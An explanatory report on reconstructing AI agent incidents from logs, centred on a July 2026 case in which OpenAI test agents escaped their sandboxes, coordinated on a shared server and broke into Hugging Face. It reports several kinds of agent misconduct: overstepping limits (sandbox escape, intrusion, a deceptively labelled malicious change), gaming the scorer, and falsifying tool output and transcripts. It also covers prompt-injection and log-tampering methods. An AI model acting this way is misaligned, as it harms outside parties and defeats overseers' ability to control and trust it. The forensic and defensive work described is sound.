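# Reconstructing what an AI agent did from incomplete logs and conflicting accounts

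## What evidence is left when an AI agent causes an incident?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. For example, an agent can rename a thousand files, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. The software around the model, called the scaffold, assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model generates and returns the results. Agents now write code, operate websites and send messages, often for hours without a person watching each step.

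When an agent causes harm, someone has to work out what it did. The harm can be fairly small. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a free plotting library, after the maintainer rejected its code change. An incident can also involve thousands of actions inside another company's network, as one did in July 2026.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

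On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests of its own models. In the main test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. From 8 July agents got around that isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

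Hugging Face detected the intrusion, analysed its own logs and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day and drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

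### One agent run, step by step

The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A short stretch of its run contains every step of the loop. The scaffold first instructed the model to attack a named program through one named bug; any other route would count as a failure. The model then wrote a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts or answers. It considered whether Artifactory, the internal server from which OpenAI's agents installed software packages, might leak something useful. The model then made a tool call, a request that the scaffold carries out, to create a directory on Artifactory. The result reported that the command had succeeded. The scaffold added this result to the model's input, and the loop began again with the model reasoning about what a new directory might be good for.

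Some hours later the agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program throws away the output that the bug affects. By then it had noticed other agents using the same server. To ask them for help, it created another directory named zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA. Other agents found it and answered by creating directories of their own.

The transcript of a run is the stored sequence of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Some steps also leave traces outside the transcript.

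| Step | Trace in the transcript | Trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The task text that the model received | The developer's settings for the test |
| Reasoning | The chain of thought | None, unless the agent copies it into a note or message |
| Tool call | The text of the request | The new directory on Artifactory, and possibly entries in network logs |
| Result | The text that the scaffold returned | The state of the server itself |
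| Next step | New reasoning and a new request | The replies of other agents, in their transcripts and on the board |

The agent's reasoning is the easiest evidence to lose because it is stored in only one place, which the developer controls. Evidence of actions is harder to lose, because an action on a shared server appears both as a request in the transcript and as a change on the server. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on having both records. They used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of about 1.2 million message board entries to trace messages back to the agents that had written and read them.

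A transcript can also be much longer than the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account at a given moment. The model no longer has access to text that has dropped out of the window. Most of the July transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). An agent near the end of such a run may have no access to the start of the run except through notes. A container reset, which restarts the agent's working environment from an earlier state, can also remove part of the record.

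### Records, statements and recollections

Investigators have three kinds of evidence. The first is records, of which the transcript is the richest. External records are logs that the agent did not write, kept by systems it acted on, such as database or network logs. They are valuable because they have a separate origin, as the July case shows. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, and it had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same third-party account. Until then, the two companies had been investigating parts of the same event separately. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental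 attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack.

Another kind of evidence is the self-report, which is any statement by an agent about what it did or why, made during the run or afterwards. The July agents left an enormous number of self-reports during the run, in their reasoning and on the board. There are almost none from afterwards for the model that drove most of the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not question it.

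A record can contain an agent's statement, and it helps to distinguish the two. The server's entry for PHASEONE10841's directory is a record of the directory's name and creation time. The claim in the name that the bug leads nowhere is a self-report and could be wrong. The distinction matters more when an agent has a reason to mislead. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under the label "isolated diagnostics". The repository's history is good evidence that the agent wrote those words, but very poor evidence of what the change was for.

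The remaining kind of evidence is people's recollections. Engineers remember what they configured, which alerts they saw and what they decided. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets under examination, which no transcript contains. Even careful people forget such details quickly. The three investigators published less than four weeks after the first round of their own analysis, at the end of July, but their description of that round lists several searches and then "some other sweeps we no longer recall".

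### What was done, why, and who or what is responsible

These are separate questions, and good evidence on one can be nearly worthless on another.

Records are the main evidence of what the agents did. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker events and used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It could tell how the attackers got in and how far they went, but not which model had powered the agents, and it had no access to their reasoning.

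An agent's motive is harder to establish than its actions, because the same act can fit several motives. Anthropic writes that the agent in the matplotlib case attacked the maintainer to coerce a change of decision. The published article proves the attack, but further evidence is needed to show its purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, explains why motive matters in practice. Suppose a company catches a model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to speed the system up, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for human approval is enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter. The essay calls the act a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead.

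Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, included the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?" The transcripts offer a partial answer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every motive the agents expressed. It found an interest in the workings of the scorer, the program that would grade them, in 97 transcripts, an interest in task solutions or other agents' runs in 89, and a wish to help fellow agents in 21. The team did not have time to check the tags closely, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They still show a range of motives that an investigator would miss by looking only at the attacked servers, where all of these agents were taking part in the same break-in. In a smaller sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the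 team found that agents often wrote that their conduct was outside the task. If that text reflects what drove them, their conduct was misalignment rather than a mistake under the essay's definition.

Deciding who was responsible for an incident requires evidence about the people involved and the conditions they worked under. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced suspicious network scanning to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. The company patched the server and resumed testing on 7 July. According to the report, the message board's existence was not apparent at that time to the leaders in charge of incident response. Investigators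 would need alert tickets, internal messages and interviews to establish who told whom and what each person understood, because agent transcripts can't show this.

Some of the responsibility may lie with the design of the test and the training of the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. It also reports that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced it. Checking this claim requires access to training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had asked in July for outside investigators to have that access, along with complete transcripts,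 interviews with staff and the ability to run the models. The agreed terms of the August investigation were narrower. They covered the test's role but excluded the causes in training, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but depends largely on OpenAI for information about responsibility.

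Legal responsibility requires different evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differs from the Morris Worm, a self-copying program that escaped its author's control in 1988. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins gave one possible answer, that the offence lies in knowingly hacking a site and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. He also considers the law on AI-enabled hacking unclear. On that reading, the agents' many written admissions that they were out of bounds bear directly on their motives but do not by themselves establish what anyone at OpenAI knew.

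### How an agent incident differs from a software fault

Ordinary software usually fails again when given the same input and starting state, so a programmer can trace the failure to the faulty line, though timing faults are a familiar exception. An AI agent can act differently on the same input, because its language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and the system normally picks among them at random. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a code library, but errors already in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the block without fixing the errors. At that rate, an investigator who repeated the task ten times would have about a one in four chance of seeing no workaround. One failure to reproduce an agent's behavior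 is therefore weak evidence that the behavior was a fluke or that somebody misreported it.

Faithfully repeating an agent's run also requires its original environment. According to the essay, this means at least the transcript and a copy of the file system as it was at the time, though even these may not be enough if the agent interacted with live external services. After the July incident, Hugging Face closed the security holes the agents had used to get in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, and access to the main model was restricted.

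Investigators do have the agent's written reasoning, which a crash report never contains. An agent writes its reasons as it responds to a situation, whereas an ordinary program logs messages that a programmer wrote in advance for foreseen faults. In July, one agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task, and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent came across the same campaign, described it in its reasoning as malicious activity, and stayed out for reasons that investigators could not have learned from the server logs.

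An agent can comment on its own conduct, and it can also write with a reader in mind. The July agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Of those that Wijk and colleagues studied, at least 20% expressed interest in tampering with the transcript, and about 7% managed to insert some false tool output. As far as the team could find, all of the false output was in small tests. Where the agents gave a reason for wanting to tamper, it was to deceive the automated scorer, but the altered transcripts went to the human investigators.

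## How do an agent's logs come to be incomplete or wrong?

The falsified tool output in the July transcripts is an unusual defect. Most gaps in an agent's record occur because nobody set up a program to log the event, a restart erased a log file, or a company deleted old data on schedule. The cause of a gap determines what an investigator can infer from it. A missing entry is good evidence that an agent didn't open a file if the log reliably records every file the agent opens, but weak evidence if the log sometimes skips entries.

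### What a full record would contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the information that could confirm or exclude each one. They sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, scaffold and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular run, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors, a term that does not assume a human-like mind, are visible failures in which the agent overlooks an input, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a sound plan incorrectly.

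| Information | Examples | Causes it can help to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside text given to the model, reasoning, actions, timestamps | All three groups. User prompts and outside text bear on context, scaffold logs on system factors, and reasoning and actions on everything |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, training details, model version and settings, access to the model | Mainly system factors. Settings and model access also let investigators re-create the run, which can help with all three groups |
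| Tool information | Versions, permissions, errors, the tool's state before and after use | Contextual factors |

In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to disclose a user's confidential data. The public advisories describe this outcome, but Ezell and colleagues point out that they don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. These errors, one of understanding and the other of decision, might need different fixes. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the activity log to include the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning and the output.

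Tool information can fill gaps that even a good activity log leaves. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which will not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a site's data-collection policy in an earlier session.

### Events that never reach the log

Many computer systems log commands but not the text that prompted them. Suppose a coding agent deletes a directory after reading a project file that describes the directory as obsolete. The operating system's log may contain the deletion, the time and the account, but it will not contain the project file's text. If someone later edits that file, the evidence of why the agent deleted the directory may be lost. An investigator with only the command log could easily conclude that the agent was reckless.

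The July transcripts did contain the text the models saw, but each had only an approximate start and end time, with no timestamps for the individual actions in between. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

A vendor's documentation can also be wrong about what its product logs. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026), a researcher at the monitoring company Datadog, tested Microsoft's service for building agents. Knowles created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four kinds of event that Microsoft had documented were missing: changes to an agent's authentication, changes to its logging settings, sharing and publication. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in later tests the events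 for authentication and logging settings appeared only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. The missing event for logging settings is a particular problem for investigators, who may be unable to tell whether an agent with no recorded conversations for a given week was idle or somebody had switched off the recording.

Logs have also missed ordinary file access. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without recording the access in the customer's audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman found the fault by chance while testing a product that depended on the log. Another researcher had reported it a year earlier. Microsoft told Korman that it had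 no plans to inform customers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August 2025. An organisation's Copilot logs from before that date may therefore have gaps that it doesn't know about.

*AI assistant*, an article on the German technology news site heise, reports that the fault produced an empty log entry, whereas Pistachio reports an empty log. The difference would matter in an investigation, because an entry without a file name would at least show that someone had used Copilot at that moment.

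Investigators can check a logging system the way Knowles did, by carrying out known actions and looking for the entries. But the result describes the system only on the day of the test, and vendors change their software. Korman reported the Copilot fault on 4 July and returned to collect more evidence on 10 July, but the product already behaved differently. A logging system that was faulty during an incident could therefore pass a test weeks later.

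### Instructions the model no longer had

A complete log can still mislead if it contains text that had dropped out of the model's context window. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. In a message that Willison quotes, Yue explains that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room. Yue's instruction was lost in the process. The agent kept running commands to clear out old mail while Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

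If Yue's explanation is right, the model did not have the instruction when it began deleting, even though the instruction appears near the top of the saved chat. Someone reading only that chat could reasonably conclude that the agent had disobeyed it. To check the explanation, an investigator would need the exact input to the model at each step, or at least the shortened text that compaction produced. Those inputs would also help show why the agent kept deleting after Yue's later orders to stop, which compaction does not explain. Either the scaffold failed to pass those orders on in time, or the model received them and carried on.

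### Resets and early endings

A container reset can remove recent steps from both the transcript and the agent's own memory. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the July transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because of resets. One agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages on the shared board that it had written but did not remember sending. A reset had wiped the steps in which it wrote them, but the messages survived because they were stored on the server.

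To estimate the loss, the team assumed that all the resets were similar to those whose duration they could judge fairly confidently. This gave 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the message board. The team thought this overstated the lost activity and settled on 3 to 4%, which agreed with a separate check based on tracing messages to whoever wrote them. OpenAI withheld the reasons for the downward correction as intellectual property. Outside readers therefore cannot check an adjustment that roughly halves the estimate, although the agreement with the second method makes it more credible.

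An unknown share of the transcripts also appear to stop too early. Three messages reached the board about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the transcripts of their probable authors had ended. The latest came from a background program that the agent had started much earlier. The container must still have been running, which suggests that the agent was too, but the container may have kept running after the agent stopped.

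Some transcripts may end because the agent itself stopped. A large share of the agents stopped at about the same time, around the start of 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Investigators cannot tell from the last line of a transcript whether the agent stopped or only the recording did, so they need other evidence to conclude that an agent gave up or took no further part.

### Accounts and names that do not identify the actor

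Logs usually identify an account, which several people and programs may share. If an agent opens files through an employee's account, the server may attribute every access to the employee. Microsoft intends to avoid this by logging Copilot's file reads as Copilot interactions, separately from files the user opens directly. Korman considers that design correct, and it is better for an investigator, who would otherwise have to ask the employee which files they had opened.

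The problem was harder in the July case, because hundreds of agents shared one server that was not designed to keep its users' activity apart. The agents used names they had made up on the message board. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only during their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to a later agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841, the founder of the board. That later agent assigned work to hundreds of others, so the misreading had hidden one of the main organisers. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing identifiers for the session, the user and the model or software component alongside every log, which would make such guesswork unnecessary.

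### Redacted and falsified records

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty such quotations in the published version, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the rest. They state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The redactions still limit how far outsiders can check the findings, especially those about motive, where an agent's exact wording can matter.

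Falsification is more serious because it affects the evidence the investigators used. At least 96 of the July transcripts, about 7%, contain false tool output. The real number is probably somewhat higher, since the automated search that produced this count missed several cases, including one in PHASEONE10841's transcript.

The known cases were small tests and easy to spot, which is only partly reassuring because subtle falsification would be harder to find. The team looked for subtler and larger cases and found none, though it accepts that it may have missed something. It argues that these tests fall far short of tampering that hides all trace of itself, and that if agents had got that far, some intermediate attempts should have turned up. This argument is fairly strong for techniques that agents developed gradually and shared on the board, as they did with the ones in the tests, but weaker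 for a single agent that succeeded alone.

### Why an external record outranks a log the agent could write to

When an agent can write to a log, each entry is reliable only if the agent has left it alone. The agent might alter the file to hide something or delete it while clearing disk space, and the investigator finds the same missing entries either way. If the log is on another company's server, the agent would have to break into that server to change it, and a container reset doesn't affect it.

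Several July agents noticed that they could edit log files inside their own containers and correctly concluded that those files were not the authoritative record. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were a separate copy, and the team found no agent that had changed past entries in it.

An external record deserves this higher rank only for events it covers and only while the agent has no control over it. A server log can establish that a request arrived, but not what the model had read before sending it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on the computers running Artifactory, the server that held the board, and could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators think significant alteration unlikely, because they found some failed attempts to do this in their transcripts and saw little reason for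 agents to bother. But their transcripts covered activity only up to 13 July. A copy of the board made that evening would have been better evidence than the 20 July copy.

### What a hash chain can and cannot expose

Engineers can make a log harder to alter unnoticed by linking its entries with a hash function, H. A hash function turns any input into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same value, and with a well-designed function nobody can feasibly find a second input that gives it too. In a hash chain, the value for each entry depends on that entry and on the value before it:

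h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Take a log with three entries: the agent opened a database, deleted a table, and reported that the task was complete. To keep the arithmetic small, represent the entries by the numbers 12, 45 and 30, and start with h(0) = 0. Let H multiply the previous value by 10, add the new entry, and take the remainder after division by 97. (A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, because anyone could find matching inputs for this one.)

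- h(1): 10 × 0 + 12 = 12, remainder **12**
- h(2): 10 × 12 + 45 = 165, remainder **68**
- h(3): 10 × 68 + 30 = 710, remainder **31**

Suppose someone changes the second entry from "deleted a table" to "read a table", which is represented by 44. Recalculating the chain then gives 67 for that entry, but the log still has 68, which exposes the edit. A more careful intruder would also replace the later values, producing a consistent chain of 12, 67 and 21. The only way to catch this is to have kept the original final value, 31, somewhere the intruder could not reach.

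| What happened to the log | Values in the log | Exposed by the log alone? | Exposed by a final value stored elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited entry 2 and left the values | 12, 68, 31 | Yes, entry 2 now gives 67 | Yes |
| Someone edited entry 2 and recalculated | 12, 67, 21 | No | Yes, 21 is not 31 |
| Someone removed entry 3 | 12, 68 | No | Yes, the chain ends at 68 |
| The system never logged the deletion | 12, 53 | No | No, the stored value is also 53 |

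The bottom row matters most for agent incidents. If the deletion never reached the log, the system would have chained the opening of the database directly to the final report (10 × 12 + 30 = 150, remainder 53), and every check would succeed. A hash chain would therefore not have revealed the missing Copilot entries. It would not have corrected the falsified tool results in July either, because those were false before the chain could seal them.

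This method works better for resets and early endings, provided the system regularly sends the latest value and the number of entries to a separate machine. If a reset then returned the log to its first entry, the count on the separate machine would show that two more entries had existed. Their contents could be recovered only if the system had sent the entries themselves.

### How long companies keep logs, and what the law requires

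Logs can also be missing because a company deleted them or never stored them. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic stored the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default unless the law required it.

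Some harm takes more than thirty days to surface. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a supplier's bank details on 1 March, and on 15 April the supplier asks about a missing payment. The developer would have deleted the prompts and reasoning about two weeks earlier. The bank would probably still have a record of the payment, so investigators could find out where the money went but not why the agent redirected it.

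Activity logs take up storage and often contain personal and confidential information, so there are reasons not to keep them all indefinitely. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation requires. They would also keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. That seems sensible, though an extension helps only if someone notices the problem before the default period ends.

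A company could arguably comply with the logging rules in the European Union's AI Act while omitting much of what an investigator of an agent incident would need. *Article 12* of the Act requires "high-risk" systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law firm Cooley lists high-risk uses in employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not mention prompts, reasoning or tool results.

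Two further articles govern how long companies must keep these logs. Article 19, as published by the law firm activeMind.legal, applies to providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the matching duty for deployers, which use the system. Both must keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the company's control. An agent's provider may hold the model's reasoning while the deployer holds the tool records, so investigators may need records from both to reconstruct a single run.

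None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, largely because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. For the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

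Even if these articles had been in force, they would probably not have required OpenAI to keep the July transcripts, because testing an unreleased model's hacking ability is not among the high-risk uses that Cooley lists. Many everyday coding and email agents would fall outside the rules for the same reason. For those agents, whether the record survives depends mostly on the developer's retention policy and the terms its customers have agreed to.

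## How can a timeline be rebuilt, and how much of it is missing?

The records that survive an incident usually come from several machines, each with its own clock. Sorting the entries by timestamp gives a first timeline, but differences between the clocks can put an effect before its cause. The timeline also omits any event that no system recorded, so investigators need to estimate how many are missing.

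### Which event came first

Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of two events. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detection software handles time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% had clocks within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Clocks may be better now, but an investigator can't assume that about a particular machine.

A timestamp may record when a machine carried out an action or when the log entry later reached a central collector. Network delays can make entries arrive out of order, even if every clock is right.

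According to Heinzl and Nissl, timestamps from two machines prove which event came first only when they differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' known maximum errors. If each clock is accurate to within 15 seconds, for example, events with timestamps 20 seconds apart could have happened in either order.

Messages can settle the order without any clock. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before", written a → b, by three rules:

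- If a and b belong to the same process and a comes first, then a → b. (A process is any sequence of events with a fixed order, such as one agent's run.)
- If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other under these rules, even if a perfect clock would show that one came earlier.

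Take three agents, A, B and C, on separate machines whose clocks are each accurate to within 15 seconds.

| Event | Time in that machine's log |
|---|---|
| A posts a stolen password on a message board | 10:00:30 |
| B reads A's message | 10:00:05 |
| B logs in to a server with the password | 10:00:20 |
| C logs in to the same server with a password it found itself | 10:00:10 |

According to the timestamps, B read the message 25 seconds before A wrote it. That is impossible, so the true order is A's post, B's reading of it, then B's login. The order could not be determined from the timestamps alone, because they are less than 30 seconds apart.

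The message also helps correct the clocks. A's clock must be at least 25 seconds ahead of B's. Since neither clock is more than 15 seconds out, A's must be at least 10 seconds fast and B's at least 10 seconds slow. B therefore logged in between 10:00:30 and 10:00:35, assuming the clock errors did not change in between. C logged in by 10:00:25 at the latest, so C logged in before B. The original timestamps were only 10 seconds apart, which was too close to establish the order.

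In Lamport's terms the two logins are still concurrent, because no message connects them. The distinction between ordered and concurrent events helps an investigator judge whether one agent influenced another. If a → b, a could have affected b but may not have. If a and b are concurrent, neither could have affected the other through the messages on record.

The distinction helped explain how habits spread among the July agents. At 21:13 on 9 July, one agent created a directory on the message board as its personal mailbox. About five hours later, another agent did the same. Wijk and colleagues think the second agent invented the idea independently, even though the timestamps suggest copying. In its reasoning, it described mailboxes as a new convention that it might introduce. The earliest clear case of copying that they found came later, when the transcript records an agent inspecting another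 agent's mailbox about seven minutes after it was created and then making its own.

A missing message is weaker evidence than a recorded one. Some of the July agents exchanged files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, so two agents with no recorded contact on the board may still have been in touch. Investigators need good records of the channels agents could have used before they can conclude that the agents acted independently.

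Lamport also describes a way to build the order of events into the records from the start. Each process keeps a counter that rises between events, and each message carries the sender's current number. The receiver then moves its own counter past that number. In the example, A's post could be 1, B's reading 2 and B's login 3. An earlier event in a chain of messages always has a smaller number, whatever the clocks show. But a smaller number alone does not show that an event happened earlier. C's login could also be 1, even if it happened after B's login.

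### Estimating times that the log never recorded

Knowing the order of events does not show how quickly they followed one another. Because the July transcripts lacked timestamps for individual actions, Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. Their method had four steps:

1. They found points where the agent had seen the real time, for example because it ran a command that prints the date or received a web response with a fresh timestamp. A program extracted these times and discarded any that conflicted with the transcript's order or with its start and end times. For some runs, they also used the time when the agent's first post appeared on the message board.
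2. Between two known times, they spaced the transcript's entries evenly.
3. Before the first known time and after the last, they extended the pace of the nearest known times, provided at least four of them fitted a straight line well. Otherwise they spaced the entries evenly up to the approximate start or end of the run.
4. They adjusted the results for container resets, by a method that OpenAI redacted.

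The second step is linear interpolation. If an agent saw the time t₁ and then, n entries later, the time t₂, the estimate for the entry k places after the first is:

t = t₁ + (k/n) × (t₂ − t₁)

The method assumes that every entry took the same amount of time, so one slow command can make its estimates wrong. Suppose an agent saw the time 14:00:00 and, 40 entries later, 14:10:00. The method allows 15 seconds for each entry, so it puts the tenth at 14:02:30. But if a single command near the start took eight minutes, the tenth entry happened at about 14:08:30, six minutes later than estimated.

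To test their estimates, Wijk and colleagues hid one known time, estimated it from the known times around it and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the errors were no more than about a minute, and 99.8% were no more than five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours.

The test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, as the team acknowledges. It used a hidden time only if other known times were close by on both sides, and known times tend to cluster. Consider an agent that checks the time 20 times in ten minutes and then not at all for three hours. Nearly all the tests would come from the ten minutes, where they are easy, although most of the agent's actions may fall in the three hours. The test is also little help in judging estimates at the start and end of a run, where the team had to extend a trend.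 The team expects some of those estimates to be wrong by hours.

In a fairer but small test, the team picked 20 actions at random and compared its times for them with exact times retrieved by OpenAI. Ten of the team's times came from the transcript, and these were right to within a few seconds. The other ten were estimated from the known times before and after them, and these were right to within a few minutes. Ten estimates are too few to rule out a serious problem. If a quarter of all the estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still include none of the bad ones about 6% of the time.

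Estimates of this quality are good enough for most of the July timeline. For example, an agent first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July, and an error of a few minutes would not change the account of what followed. Timings in seconds are less reliable. One agent's transcript ends roughly 22 seconds after the agent first falsified a tool result, and the team infers that the agent probably crashed its own run. The order of events is reliable because both are in the same transcript, but the 22-second interval is less certain because it comes from the end of a run.

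Small errors also matter when investigators want to know which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool output before another agent announced a working technique to the whole board. The team does not know why the earlier methods failed to spread, but gives inaccurate timestamps as one possible explanation. Another case appeared to predate the board itself, but the team now thinks this was a mistake caused by a transcript in the wrong order, a very inaccurate estimate, or an event that was not falsification.

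Investigators can check an estimated timeline against time anchors, which Heinzl and Nissl define as events whose time is known independently. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts also show that the agents lost access then. This supports the general timeline but can't confirm estimates to the minute. Anchors also help expose a wrong clock or a forged log. A forger can invent consistent times, so a log with no internal contradictions may still be fake.

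### How much of the activity the transcripts contained

A timeline can be accurate about every event in it and still omit most of an incident. By their second visit to OpenAI, on 5 August, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. The team could not tell from these transcripts how many others the search had missed. To find out, they needed a separate record of the same activity, and the message board was one.

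The team picked 100 messages at random, excluding fragments of files, and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The team traced only three of these to agents in its transcripts, and a more detailed search by OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of those to agents in the transcripts. After allowing for agents the search had missed, the estimate was that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

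That estimate covers only activity related to the attack. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts for signs of the attack, so the transcripts probably contained a smaller share of everything else the agents did.

For the team's third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address followed by "zz", the letters with which agents began their messages. Almost any agent that used the board would leave this trace, whatever it was doing there, whereas the first search had relied on a list of things that someone expected an attacker to mention. The new search produced 1,196 transcripts, which brought the team's total to about 1,300.

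The team then drew a new random sample of 100 messages, and an AI agent searched the transcripts for the author of each one. It found the exact action that had written 93 of them. For another six, it found the probable author but not the action, in most cases because the transcript ended too early or a reset had erased that part of the run. The remaining message had no identifiable author. (The published breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group instead of six, possibly because one of them fits two categories.)

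A binomial interval shows how much a result like this could owe to chance. If the transcripts contain a share p of all the messages, the probability of tracing exactly k messages in a random sample of n is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

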